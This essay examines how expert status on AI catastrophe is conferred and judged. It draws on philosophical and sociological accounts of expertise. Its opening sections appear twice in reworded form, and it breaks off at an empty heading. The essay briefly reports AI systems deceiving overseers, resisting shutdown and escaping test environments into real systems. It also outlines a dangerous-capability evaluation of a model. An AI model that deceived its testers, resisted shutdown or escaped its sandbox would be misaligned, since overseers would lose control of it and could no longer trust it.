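# Reputation and Expertise on AI Risk: Who Confers Expert Status and How to Judge It

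## What it is to be an expert, and what it is to be reputed one

People who study or build artificial intelligence disagree about whether it could cause a global disaster, up to human extinction, and governments, journalists and donors turn to some of them as experts on the question. An expert knows far more about a subject than most people do. A reputation for expertise is other people's belief that someone has such knowledge. In medicine and engineering the two usually go together, because others can see whether patients recover and bridges stand. AI has never caused a disaster on this scale, so reputations on the subject form without being corrected by such visible results.

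In early September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a frontier company (one that develops the most capable AI models). He wrote on X that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and his posts reportedly reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). TechSpot reported that he had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Within a month he testified before the New York City Council (Jamaica Observer, *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower*, 2026).

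More senior people had said much the same before Coxon. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Jan Leike's nearly identical post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg attributes Coxon's larger audience, some sixteen times Leike's, mostly to timing, since the public had meanwhile turned against data centers, and warns that its size is no evidence that his claim is more credible than the earlier ones. Coxon may know a great deal, but a councillor who had heard only about his audience couldn't tell.

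The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), distinguishes an objective expert, who has the knowledge, from a reputational expert, who is "someone widely believed to be an expert", whether or not the belief is true. The second definition depends on the first, because to believe that someone is an expert is to believe that they know certain things, and that belief can be false. If "expert" meant only "person with the reputation", there would be nothing for the reputation to be about. Eder and Brössel, in a reference entry also titled *Experts*, add that calling a successful quack a fake would then be a contradiction. Not everyone accepts that reputation depends on a prior idea of expertise as knowledge. On attributional accounts, being treated as an expert is what makes someone one, and network accounts place expertise in linked people, tools and institutions.

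### What objective expertise requires

According to Goldman, an expert in a domain has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, or both, than the vast majority of people. This isn't sufficient, because if nearly everyone is badly mistaken, Jones could do better than them by avoiding two or three common errors and still not be an expert. Goldman therefore also requires an expert to have a substantial number of true beliefs about the domain, though he admits that the threshold is very vague. An expert must also be able to work out true answers to new questions by drawing on the relevant beliefs or consulting the right outside data.

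The skill requirement matters because access to an expert can give someone true beliefs without making them an expert. In *Experts*, Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician friend who immediately answers all his questions. Max can therefore form true beliefs on almost any mathematical question, but nobody would call him a mathematician. Grundmann concludes that definitions of expertise in terms of true belief fail. Eder and Brössel think that requiring experts to be able to reach new results excludes people like Max, who can only adopt what others have found. An official or reporter with one very good source inside a frontier AI company is roughly in Max's position.

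In 2018 Goldman wrote out the comparison and the threshold as separate definitions. Under TL1 (for "truth-linked"), someone is an expert about a domain if and only if they have more true beliefs and fewer false beliefs about it than most people do. TL2 adds that the absolute number of their true beliefs must be very substantial. Suppose an astronomer has just discovered a planet in a distant galaxy and knows three things about it, while everyone else knows nothing. She is an expert on the planet under TL1 but not under TL2. TL2 seems right, because three true beliefs are too few for expertise, however little everyone else knows.

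A forum post, *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, argues that AI forecasting has no real experts, or at least none on the level of the physicists who predicted what an atomic bomb could do. It still recommends giving the pioneers' views more weight than most other sources. These two positions are consistent. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) treats epistemic authority as a relation between two people, one of whom is in a better position to know, whereas an expert has to cross an absolute threshold. A city councillor can sensibly learn from Coxon even if Coxon falls short of TL2.

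It is hard to decide where to put the threshold. Eder and Brössel report the objection that most of what Newton and Copernicus believed about astrophysics was false, so a strict threshold would disqualify both. One remedy is to let the threshold vary with the period, and Grundmann's examples show the limits of this. Ptolemy was an expert astronomer in his time, though a schoolchild now knows things he didn't. Franz Gall, the phrenologist, was never an expert, because the shape of a skull is no guide to personality. The people who have thought longest about a young field are not automatically experts in it. They may be like Gall, or like Ptolemy, who was wrong about a lot but could say roughly where Mars would be next month.

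The clause about false beliefs can also mislead if it is read as a count of errors. Grundmann notes that someone with no interest in a subject has hardly any beliefs about it, and so hardly any false ones, while a working expert has thousands and will get many of them wrong. By that count, a researcher who has published forty forecasts about AI would look worse than a colleague who has published none.

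Goldman also distinguishes a domain's primary questions, which its researchers most want to answer, from its secondary questions, which concern the existing evidence and arguments and what prominent researchers make of them. He allows that someone who has mastered only the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense. Two people could both know every argument about AI catastrophe, who made it and who replied, and still reach opposite conclusions about whether catastrophe is coming. Both would be experts in the weak sense, but at most one would be right about the question a government wants answered. Interviews and examinations mostly test knowledge of the secondary questions.

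### Two different mistakes about experts

A person can have competence, reputation, both or neither, which gives four cases. Grundmann discusses three of the people in the table, and the example of the child comes from Goldman.

| | Competent | Not competent |
|---|---|---|
| **Reputed an expert** | Ptolemy, on astronomy, in his own time | Franz Gall, on reading personality from the skull |
| **Not reputed an expert** | Srinivasa Ramanujan, before G. H. Hardy brought him from India to Cambridge | A nine-year-old who recites an advanced theorem to a passer-by |

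Trusting a Gall means acting on bad advice. A reputed expert who overrates the danger of AI might persuade a legislature to stop useful work, and one who underrates it might persuade the legislature to leave a fatal risk alone. Overlooking a Ramanujan means going without good advice, and the people who overlook him usually never find out, because nobody keeps a record of the warnings an unknown person would have given. Conferrers are the people and bodies that mark others out as experts through awards, appointments, invitations or grants. I expect them to take more care to avoid endorsing a Gall, which would embarrass them, than to avoid overlooking a Ramanujan, which would usually go unnoticed.

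## What it is to be an expert, and what it is to be reputed one

People who study or build artificial intelligence disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning a global disaster, up to human extinction. Governments, journalists and donors turn to some of them as experts on the question. An expert, in the ordinary sense, knows far more about a subject than most people do. A reputation for expertise is other people's belief that someone has such knowledge. In medicine and engineering, expertise and reputation usually match, because others can see whether patients recover and bridges stand. An AI catastrophe has never happened, so reputations for expertise on the subject form without outcomes to correct them.

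In early September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the frontier companies (those that develop the most capable AI models). He wrote on X that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). TechSpot reported that he had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Within a month he testified before the New York City Council (Jamaica Observer, *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower*, 2026).

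More senior people had said much the same before Coxon. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Jan Leike's nearly identical post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Coxon's audience was some sixteen times Leike's. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mostly to timing, since the public had meanwhile turned against data centers, and warns that the size of the audience is no evidence that Coxon's claim is more credible than the earlier ones. Coxon may know a great deal, but a councillor who had heard only about the size of his audience couldn't tell.

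The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), distinguishes an objective expert, who has the knowledge, from a reputational expert, who is "someone widely believed to be an expert". He defines the reputational sense in terms of the objective one. To believe that someone is an expert is to believe that they know certain things, and that belief can be false. If "expert" meant only "person with the reputation", the reputation would have nothing to be about. Eder and Brössel, in a reference entry also titled *Experts*, add that it would then be a contradiction to call a successful quack a fake. Not everyone accepts that the objective sense comes first. On attributional accounts, a community makes people experts by treating them as experts, and on network accounts, expertise lies in linked people, tools and institutions.

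### What objective expertise requires

For Goldman, an expert in a domain has more true beliefs about it than the vast majority of people, fewer false ones, or both. This comparison is not enough, because if nearly everyone is full of error, someone could meet it just by avoiding two or three popular mistakes. Goldman therefore also requires a substantial number of true beliefs, though he admits that this threshold is very vague. An expert must also have the skill to work out true answers to new questions, knowing which of those beliefs to draw on or which outside data to consult.

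The skill requirement excludes people who only get their answers from others. In *Experts*, Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician for a friend, who immediately answers whatever he asks. Max can therefore form true beliefs on almost any mathematical question, but nobody would call him a mathematician. Grundmann concludes that definitions of expertise in terms of true belief fail. Eder and Brössel think that requiring experts to be able to reach new results solves the problem, since Max can only adopt what someone else has found. An official or a reporter with one very good source inside a frontier AI company is roughly in Max's position.

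In 2018 Goldman gave two definitions of an expert. TL1 (for "truth-linked") uses only the comparison, so someone is an expert about a domain if and only if they have more true beliefs and fewer false beliefs about it than most people do. TL2 adds the threshold, requiring that the absolute number of the person's true beliefs also be very substantial. Consider an astronomer who has just discovered a planet in a distant galaxy and knows three facts about it, when nobody else knows any. She is an expert on the planet under TL1 but not under TL2. TL2 seems right, because three facts are too few, however little everyone else knows.

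Some people think AI forecasting is in about this state. A forum post, *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, argues that it has no real experts, or at least none on the level of the physicists who predicted what an atomic bomb could do. The post still recommends giving the pioneers' views more weight than most other sources. These two claims are consistent. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) treats epistemic authority as a relation between two people, one of whom is better placed to know, whereas an expert must meet an absolute threshold. A city councillor can sensibly learn from Coxon even if Coxon falls short of TL2.

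It is hard to decide where to put the threshold. Eder and Brössel report the objection that most of what Newton and Copernicus believed about astrophysics was false, so a strict threshold would disqualify both. One remedy is to let the threshold vary with the period. In Grundmann's examples, Ptolemy was an expert astronomer in his time, though a schoolchild now knows things he didn't, but the phrenologist Franz Gall was never an expert, because the shape of a skull is no guide to personality. So the people who have thought longest about a young field are not necessarily experts in it. They may be like Ptolemy, who was wrong about a lot but could say roughly where Mars would be next month, or like Gall, who relied on evidence that had no bearing on personality.

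The clause about false beliefs also needs care. Grundmann notes that someone with no interest in a subject has hardly any beliefs about it, and so hardly any false ones, while a working expert has many and will get some wrong. If we only counted errors, a researcher who has published forty forecasts about AI would look worse than a colleague who has published none.

Goldman also distinguishes a domain's primary questions, the ones its researchers most want to answer, from its secondary questions, which concern the existing evidence and arguments and what prominent researchers make of them. He allows that someone who has mastered only the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense. Two people could know every argument about AI catastrophe, who made it and who replied, and still reach opposite conclusions about whether catastrophe is coming. Both would be experts in the weak sense, but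 at most one would be right about the question a government wants answered.

### Two different mistakes about experts

Competence and reputation can each be present or absent, which gives four cases. Grundmann discusses the three adults in the table, and the example of the child comes from Goldman.

| | Competent | Not competent |
|---|---|---|
| **Reputed an expert** | Ptolemy, on astronomy, in his own time | Franz Gall, on reading personality from the skull |
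| **Not reputed an expert** | Srinivasa Ramanujan, on mathematics, before G. H. Hardy brought him from India to Cambridge | A nine-year-old who recites an advanced theorem to a passer-by |

People who trust a reputed expert without real expertise, like Gall, act on bad advice. On AI, such an expert might overrate the danger and persuade a legislature to stop useful work, or underrate it and persuade the legislature to leave a fatal risk alone. People who overlook an unrecognized expert, like the young Ramanujan, go without good advice and usually never find out, because nobody keeps a record of warnings that an unknown person would have given. Conferrers (the people and bodies that mark others out as experts by awards, appointments, invitations or grants) therefore probably take more care to avoid the first mistake, which can embarrass them, than the second, which usually goes unnoticed.

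Whether it is worse to trust a false expert or to overlook a real one depends on how the advice will be used. A minister who will follow a single adviser should first demand strong evidence of expertise, since an adviser as wrong as Gall would decide everything. A committee that hears twenty witnesses and argues with them can tolerate a few weak ones, and may lose more by leaving out the person who noticed what the others missed.

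### The questions inside AI catastrophe

In the AI risk debate, "doom" covers several paths and outcomes, so it is a mistake to treat estimates of its probability as rival answers to one question. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists people who use AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, autonomous systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown, and AI that improves AI faster than anyone can follow. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has given a figure of 10 to 20 percent, which Lichtenberg reports as the odds of "AI-driven catastrophe" and Axios as the chance of human extinction. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Axios there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which might fall well short of extinction.

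To estimate how likely catastrophe is, a person needs views on at least three things: how models behave, how fast they improve, and how companies and governments will respond. Each requires different evidence. Evidence about behavior comes from tests and from incidents such as the break-ins of summer 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got out of test environments and into real computer systems. Hinton's competence in AI research did not carry over to predicting its speed. He told *The New York Times* in 2023 that he had thought general AI was decades away and was now revising that estimate down. Experience in pretraining research also doesn't help anyone foresee political responses, such as Senator Ted Cruz calling the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post.

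The guest list for a private Senate briefing in September 2026 mixed these competences. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) names Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cotra could tell senators what happened in that breach, and Hinton could explain how neural networks learn. A senator who regarded all three simply as "AI experts" would have overlooked the differences in their expertise, which were the most useful thing to know about them.

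Coxon's posts mix two claims, that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that the danger is real. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". That is strong evidence that staff hold this belief, but much weaker evidence that the belief is true. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) makes the same distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He accepts that Coxon can testify to the thinking inside the companies, but sees little reason to credit people there with broad knowledge of how the world works, including how wars work. This seems fair, but the same objection applies to Marcus. When he assures viewers that they needn't worry, he too is judging whether the danger is real, and cognitive science doesn't obviously equip him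 to do that.

Lacking one competence can make an expert's estimate of AI risk much less precise. The probability that AI escapes control and causes a global disaster is the chance that companies build vastly superhuman systems, times the chance that such systems pursue goals nobody gave them, times the chance that people then fail to stop them in time. Suppose a researcher somehow knows that the first two chances are 0.8 and 0.5, but can only say that the third is between 0.05 and 0.8. The probability of disaster is then between 2 and 32 percent, so even though the researcher is a superb expert on AI models, they can't tell whether the risk is a mild worry or an emergency.

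### An event that has not occurred

For most kinds of expert, a layperson can avoid these problems by looking at past results. Goldman lists track records among five kinds of evidence for choosing between experts, and thinks they may be the best. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people can't say today whether it will happen, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who know no astronomy can infer that she knows something they don't.

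Judging forecasters by their results requires a series of forecasts that can be checked, and forecasts of AI catastrophe don't provide one. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Suppose a pessimist says exactly 10 percent, a sceptic says 1 percent, and humanity survives to 2036. The pessimist gave survival a 90 percent chance and the sceptic gave it 99 percent, so an observer who began with equal confidence in both should favor the sceptic by only about 52 to 48 after ten years. Extinction would favor the pessimist by ten to one, but nobody would be alive to draw that conclusion. By contrast, if a weather forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain on a hundred different days, anyone can check the forecasts by counting the days it rained.

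Climate science, like AI risk, deals with a future nobody has seen, but it is a settled field. A commenter in the forum thread *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus* argues that AI risk isn't a field of study in that way. The commenter adds that technical researchers are perhaps the best available choice of expert but still not a good one, because their work is making progress on particular problems, not forecasting AI's worldwide effects.

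Goldman has considered the objection that if the definition of an expert is linked to truth, nobody may be able to say who was an expert until decades or centuries after the person's death. He replies, roughly, that this may be so, but facts can exist even when they are hard to discover. The reply works as a defense of the definition, since somebody alive now may have an unusually good grasp of how likely AI catastrophe is, whether or not anyone can show it. But it doesn't help a person who has to appoint an adviser this year, and if humanity went extinct, no historians would be left to settle the matter later.

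Defining experts by their evidence does not avoid the wait. Grundmann prefers such a definition, on which an expert has more evidence than most people and reasons from it more reliably. But he also requires that the expert be sufficiently competent on that basis, meaning that they form many beliefs in a way that reliably yields true ones. Nobody has been able to check whether anyone meets that requirement on the likelihood of AI catastrophe.

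## Whether recognition makes someone an expert

Nobody can yet check who is competent to judge the likelihood of AI catastrophe, but newspapers, parliaments and donors name experts on it. On an attributional account, AI risk already has experts, and anyone can identify them by looking at whom others consult. On a realist account, expertise is a competence that people have whether or not anyone notices, so the newspapers may be naming the wrong people. On a network account, the people they name may have only part of the competence they are credited with.

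### The case for recognition

The best-known line for the attributional view, which holds that expertise is a matter of reputation, comes from the philosopher Matt Stichter, who doesn't seem to hold that view. He wrote in 2015 that when someone loudly declares that he is an expert, we can always reply "Only if we say you are". Goldman quotes this as a typical statement of the view, which he rejects. But Stichter thinks a complete novice stranded alone on an island for ten years could achieve expertise at fishing with nobody there to say so. According to him, other people have to grant expert status, meaning the credit and power that come with the name. They grant it because they want something from the person, and they can refuse it or take it back. With his line, Stichter defends a community's right not to defer, without defining competence.

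Others go further. Fuller (1994) claims in the title of *The constitutively social character of expertise* that relations with other people are part of what expertise is, not just how it comes to light. Agnew, Ford and Hayes similarly describe experts as socially selected. Quast (2016), in *Expertise*, takes the word to refer essentially to a service relation, which needs a client as well as someone with knowledge. Leefmann and Lesle (2018), in *Knowledge from Scientific Expert Testimony Without Epistemic Trust*, add that however much a person knows, nobody could call them an expert if the knowledge were of no relevance to anyone else. On this view, someone who knows every crack in their bedroom ceiling is not an expert until somebody else has a use for that knowledge. This helps to explain why experts on a subject can appear suddenly. Someone who had worked out in 2005 how a language model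 might deceive its testers would have had the knowledge but hardly any clients.

Recognition also explains who gets the work when several groups could claim it. In *The Crisis of Expertise*, Eyal (2019) gives the example of a householder with a leaking pipe, who can't have two plumbers fix the same leak and compare the results. He goes by the license instead, though the licensed plumber may fail to fix the leak. Sociologists of the professions call contests over who controls a set of tasks jurisdictional struggles. Abstract knowledge helps a group win them, because a group with a general theory can present a new problem as another case of what it already handles. Railway surgeons had tied their skills to one setting, and their occupation no longer exists. If computer security engineers persuade a government that an AI escaping control is a kind of intrusion, they have gone a long way toward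 becoming its experts on AI risk, even if they have learned nothing new about AI.

Advisory bodies can also add authority to expert advice. Stephen Hilgartner's study of reports on diet from the US National Academy of Sciences treats expert advice as a performance, in which a committee argues in private and then shows the public a single agreed text. The committee's report can therefore carry more authority than its members would have had if they had published separately, even if they learned nothing from the meetings. An account of expertise that considers only what people know leaves out this added authority.

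### Circles, newcomers and impostors

Defining an expert as someone whom others believe to be an expert is circular, because each person believes only that others believe that others believe it, and so on. Grundmann avoids the circle by specifying what people believe. On his account, someone reputed to be an expert is reputed to know more about the domain than most people do. This works, but it concedes a lot, because a person can have that reputation without knowing more than most people. An attributionist who wants to concede less can define experts by how people treat them instead of what people believe about them. An expert is then someone whom courts hear as a witness, committees appoint and reporters call for comment, and people can do all of this without believing anything definite about what the person knows.

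Goldman objects that a newcomer to town can be an expert before anyone knows anything about her. The best reply separates the ability from the social role. Leefmann and Lesle say that a person can fill the role only if some other people regard her as having knowledge they need. The post *Expertise and Society* illustrates this with Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth, whom nobody trusted although she was right. It is correct that she could not do an expert's job in that position. But the Trojans needed the content of her warning, which would have been just as true and useful if they had believed it. The reply therefore supports the claim that the role requires recognition, but not the claim that recognition creates competence.

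The impostor seems a harder case because he has the reputation but lacks the knowledge. One reply is that "expert" names an office, as "judge" does. A judge who knows little law is still a judge if the government appointed her properly, and her rulings still bind. The word "expert" has sometimes been used this way. Eyal describes British merchants in the late nineteenth century who took their disputes with French customs to court. The court ordered *une expertise*, an appraisal of their goods, by local "experts" who were the merchants' French competitors. The court's order made these men the experts in the case. In the United States, supporters of regulatory commissions later wanted judges to defer to the commissions as expert bodies. One supporter admitted that a city's commissioner of health had been a harness-maker and that another had been an undertaker.

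On this view the harness-maker was not an impostor, and only someone who had forged his letter of appointment would be. That distinction fits a seat on a government panel quite well. It fits AI risk experts in general badly, because an office needs rules about who may fill it, and nobody, including a podcast host, has the authority to appoint people as experts on AI catastrophe at large. People obey even a bad judge's rulings because disputes have to end somewhere, but a seat on a panel doesn't make its holder's forecast of extinction risk any more likely to be right. In the philosopher Jamie Watson's terms, the harness-maker had administrative authority, which lets someone exercise power over others, but not epistemic authority, which concerns what others ought to believe.

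### Learning by joining a group that does the work

The most developed realist account of expertise came from Collins and Evans (2002), sociologists whose field had spent three decades showing how much social negotiation goes into closing a scientific dispute. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* accepts those findings but argues that sociologists who study only how people attach the label "expert" can't help anyone decide whom to consult. Critics had told them that observers can pick out the real experts in a debate "only after the dust has settled". Collins and Evans call this the expert's regress and reply that it is no use to governments, because officials have to choose before scientists agree. They therefore propose to treat expertise as something real that a person has before the dispute is settled.

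Collins and Evans hold that people acquire expertise by joining a group that practices an activity and working alongside its members. Much of what they learn is tacit, meaning they can use it but can't fully put it into words. Contributory expertise is enough of this skill to take a full part in the activity, such as running the experiments in a specialized science. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk about the activity as its practitioners do without being able to carry it out. A reviewer in American Scientist (2008) names Collins himself as the model case. After long research among physicists searching for gravitational waves, he could discuss the subject well enough to pass for an expert, though he couldn't perform the experiments or work through the mathematics. Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with an imitation game, in which a judge reads answers from a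 practitioner and the candidate and tries to tell which is which.

Neither kind requires a certificate, as the case of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England, shows. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on their hill farms, and the government banned the sale of sheep from the area. According to Eyal, nuclear scientists confidently predicted that the contamination would last no more than three weeks. The farmers expected it to last much longer, and some sheep still showed raised levels six years later. The scientists knew how radioactive materials behave, but not how caesium behaves in that soil or where the sheep grazed. Collins and Evans call such farmers experience-based experts. They reject the term "lay experts" because a lay person is by definition not an expert, and they stress that these experts belong to small specialist groups and are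 not scattered through the whole population.

For AI risk, this account suggests asking what a person has practiced, and with whom. Coxon's three years of pretraining work presumably make him a contributory expert on pretraining. A reporter who has spent years talking with safety researchers may have interactional expertise in their work. Nobody has contributory expertise in AI catastrophes, because nobody has taken part in one. The closest anyone can come is skill in a related activity, such as testing models or investigating incidents, and someone still has to argue that the skill carries over.

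Immersion in a group makes people good at whatever the group does, even if it is useless. A phrenologist could have become skilled at feeling the bumps on a skull. Eyal points out that astrologers, too, can claim to follow rules that they can't express. Collins and Evans deliberately judge expertise by experience rather than truth. This lets them identify experts before anyone knows the truth, but it gives them few reasons to exclude the phrenologist.

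The reviewer in American Scientist objects instead that Collins and Evans dismiss relational theories too quickly, as if they only reduced expertise to subjective attributions. The reviewer asks whether the contributors to a scientific innovation are only the authors, or also the technicians who calibrated the instruments and the critics who made the authors change their claims. The reviewer also recalls the thousands of lawsuits over the morning-sickness drug Bendectin, in which judges had to decide which fields to admit, among them epidemiology, animal experiments and structural chemistry. Each field had its own immersed practitioners, but immersion in a specialty doesn't settle whether a question belongs to that specialty. The reviewer concludes that the theory works best when one specialty is unquestionably relevant. This seems right, and AI catastrophe is close to the opposite case.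 Machine learning researchers, security specialists and scholars of international politics all have relevant practical experience, and none of these groups can show that the question belongs to it alone.

### Expertise spread over people and things

Eyal treats expertise as a capability, which we observe only through what it lets people do. He asks what must be in place for anyone to do a task at all, or to do it better, faster and with more certainty of the result. Some of what is needed lies inside a trained person, but some lies outside. For example, pilots landing an airliner must match their speed to the setting of the wings, and the right speeds change with the plane's weight. They look the speeds up on printed cards and mark them on the dial with small pointers called speed bugs. After that, they only have to see how close the needle is to a pointer and don't have to remember the numbers.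 A full description of what lands the plane would also include the second pilot, the air traffic controllers, and the maps and terms they all use to coordinate.

Eyal calls the whole arrangement a network of expertise. It includes people, devices, concepts, institutional and spatial arrangements, and even the clients, whose cooperation the task may need. An expert is someone who embodies the network for a time. How a society becomes able to do something is therefore a separate question from who gets the title for doing it, and the two answers can involve different people.

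His main case is autism. In a 2013 article he traced the steep rise in diagnoses to the period after governments moved people with intellectual disabilities out of large institutions. Parents of autistic children then joined with psychologists and therapists to build a new network around the condition. Stampnitzky (2023), in *Rethinking the “crisis of expertise”*, cites the study as an example of a problem and a network of expertise emerging together. An official who looked for expertise by listing the most eminent psychiatrists would have missed the parents.

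An example from AI risk is testing whether a new model could help a person with little training carry out a serious cyberattack. The table lists what the testers need and what happens without it.

| Part of the network | In this test | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Security specialists who write the tasks, engineers who run the model, graders, and novices who attempt the same tasks without the model | Nobody can tell how much the model adds |
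| Tools | Sealed-off computers with realistic targets, software that lets the model issue commands, full logs | The model fails for want of tools, or gets into real systems |
| Access | A version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and enough time with it | The testers measure how often the model refuses, not what it can do |
| Concepts | Uplift (how much more a person achieves with the model than without it) and a danger threshold fixed beforehand | The testers get a score that nobody can turn into a decision |
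| Institutions | An agreement on what the testers may publish, and someone with a duty to act on the result | A worrying result stays in a drawer |

Far fewer people get credit for a test result than help produce it. Some names appear on the report, the director of the testing group presents it to legislators, and an executive announces that the model is safe to release. The engineer who noticed that the model had failed forty tasks only because of a missing software package probably isn't at these events. The director may well deserve her credit, since bringing together the people and tools for such a test is also a skill. But a committee that invites her without the engineers, the logs and the model gets only part of what produced the result. If she moves to a university, she keeps her reputation but can no longer run the test. People who resign from frontier companies to speak freely are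 in a similar position, such as Coxon, who became famous in the same week that he gave up his access.

The network account has its own difficulty ruling out quacks. Stampnitzky says that she is purposefully neutral about the quality or validity of the knowledge she studies, so a stable network can count as expertise even if what it produces is false. Phrenology could qualify, since it had measuring instruments, charts, societies and paying clients. Eyal's version is less open to this problem because he speaks of doing a task better and with more certainty, a standard that a network can fail. People who test AI models for dangerous capabilities can sometimes apply this standard by checking whether a model breaks into a practice target. People who estimate the chance of human extinction have no comparable way to check their estimates.

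### The precedent of terrorism experts

As with AI risk, experts on terrorism multiplied before anyone could say who was entitled to speak. Stampnitzky's *Disciplining Terror* studies how the United States acquired these experts. In August 1961, a former convict named Leon Bearden and his sixteen-year-old son hijacked an airliner and demanded that the pilot fly to Cuba. *The New York Times* called it a "wild adventure", and officials were anxious not to overdramatize hijacking. People then generally treated such acts as ordinary crime. By the end of the 1970s, officials and researchers had grouped hijackings, bombings and kidnappings into a single problem called terrorism, and a community of experts on it had formed.

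These experts never gained control over who could join them. Stampnitzky finds that they failed to turn their field into a profession or a discipline, and that "self-proclaimed" experts therefore kept appearing in congressional hearings, on the nightly news and at scholarly conferences. They also couldn't agree on what terrorism was. A 1988 survey of the literature found researchers using more than 100 definitions. *Disciplining an Unruly Field* describes terrorism studies as booming in money, publications and aspiring experts even while its own members called it a failure. The article explains this by the field's position between other fields, where people and ideas pass through and no one controls entry.

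Sageman (2014), in *The Stagnation in Terrorism Research*, thinks the money made things worse. After the September 11 attacks, he writes, laymen controlled the funding and spent it on their own questions, while self-proclaimed experts filled the airwaves. He may be right, but he was a terrorism researcher writing about his rivals. Stampnitzky observes that when terrorism experts accuse one another of political bias, they are also trying to establish their own right to speak, and complaints about unqualified newcomers can serve the same purpose.

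People can also enter the field of AI risk without a license, so researchers who survey its experts have to decide for themselves who qualifies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), all 272 participants had either worked on AI risk for at least two years or produced at least three substantive works, and most had done both. These criteria show that a person has taken part in the field, but they don't measure whether that person has been right. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 63 percent of the AI experts it surveyed didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. The paper presents this as a sign that people can be skilled at building AI without being experts in AI safety.

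That is a reasonable inference, but it also makes familiarity with the safety literature a condition for being heard. A skeptic could answer that an astronomer doesn't need to know what a trine is to doubt astrology. This answer is weaker because instrumental convergence is an argument as well as a term, and someone who has never met that argument in any form hasn't yet weighed one of the main reasons for worry.

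The study of AI risk differs from terrorism studies in a few ways. Terrorist attacks happen, so researchers can count them, study the people who committed them and sometimes see a prediction fail. Researchers who study AI catastrophe have no cases, but they can experiment on the AI systems that worry them, which nobody could do with a terrorist organization. The frontier companies also have a power that no one had over terrorism studies. They make the models, employ many of the people who study the dangers, and decide which outsiders may examine a new system before its release, though they can't decide who talks about AI risk on television.

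### Whether public trust is part of expertise

In 2025 the philosophy journal *Diametros* published an exchange about a version of the attributional account that gives the deciding role to the general public. Alberto Giubilini, Rachel Gur-Arie and Euzebiusz Jamrozik argue that on matters affecting the public's interests, nobody has expert authority unless the public trusts them as an expert. They start from a disagreement over COVID-19 vaccines for children aged 12 to 15. The British vaccine committee advised against them because of uncertainty about safety, but a few days later the British government authorized them, citing harms such as disrupted schooling. The American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had recommended them. The three authors doubt that truth can settle who has authority in such a case, because nobody can assess it impartially. They also doubt that a majority of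 experts can settle it, because bad incentives can produce a majority. They conclude that experts need the public's trust and should earn it through humility, honesty and transparency.

Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, replies that the claim undermines itself if taken literally. If people stop trusting health officials, the officials are no longer experts, so nobody is failing to trust an expert and the three authors' original problem disappears. It is also unclear how many people have to do the trusting, or what follows if large groups trust creationists and Darwinists equally. Watson therefore reads the three more charitably, as saying that competence is objective and only authority depends on the public seeing reasons to trust. He rejects this view too. If the old books by physicians who thought bad air, or miasma, caused disease turned out to be humbler and more honest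 than those of the germ theorists, people applying a test based on trust would have to believe in miasma.

He also doubts that the public could do the job this account gives it. In 1995 Shell gave in to environmental groups, which had some academics on their side, and broke up the Brent Spar oil installation on land instead of sinking it as planned. Later analysis, which all parties accepted, found that sinking it would have been among the best options for the environment. Openness doesn't reliably produce trust either. British consumers became much less confident that a genetically modified food was safe after hearing that their government was satisfied with its safety.

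Watson seems to be right on the main point. Whether a virus is dangerous, or a model can deceive its testers, doesn't depend on whom the public likes. But his examples are easier to judge than AI catastrophe, because people later found out that the miasma theorists were wrong and that Shell's original plan was better. He also bases expert authority on processes within a field, such as long training, scrutiny by peers and agreement that independent researchers reach over many years. Parts of the AI risk field have some of these, but its researchers still disagree about whose agreement would count. When qualified people disagree about the facts, Watson advises outsiders to suspend judgment. An individual reader can do that, but a government that suspends judgment about whether to allow a new model has in effect allowed it, unless some rule forbids release in the meantime.

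Part of the opposing case still holds as a claim about who should decide. Watson himself distinguishes disputes over facts from disputes between bodies with different aims. He puts the British government's disagreement with its vaccine committee in the second group, because the committee was weighing medical risks while the government was also weighing schooling. How large a chance of disaster to accept in return for better medicine is also a question about aims, and people who know nothing about neural networks have as much at stake in it as anyone.

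### Choosing experts under each account

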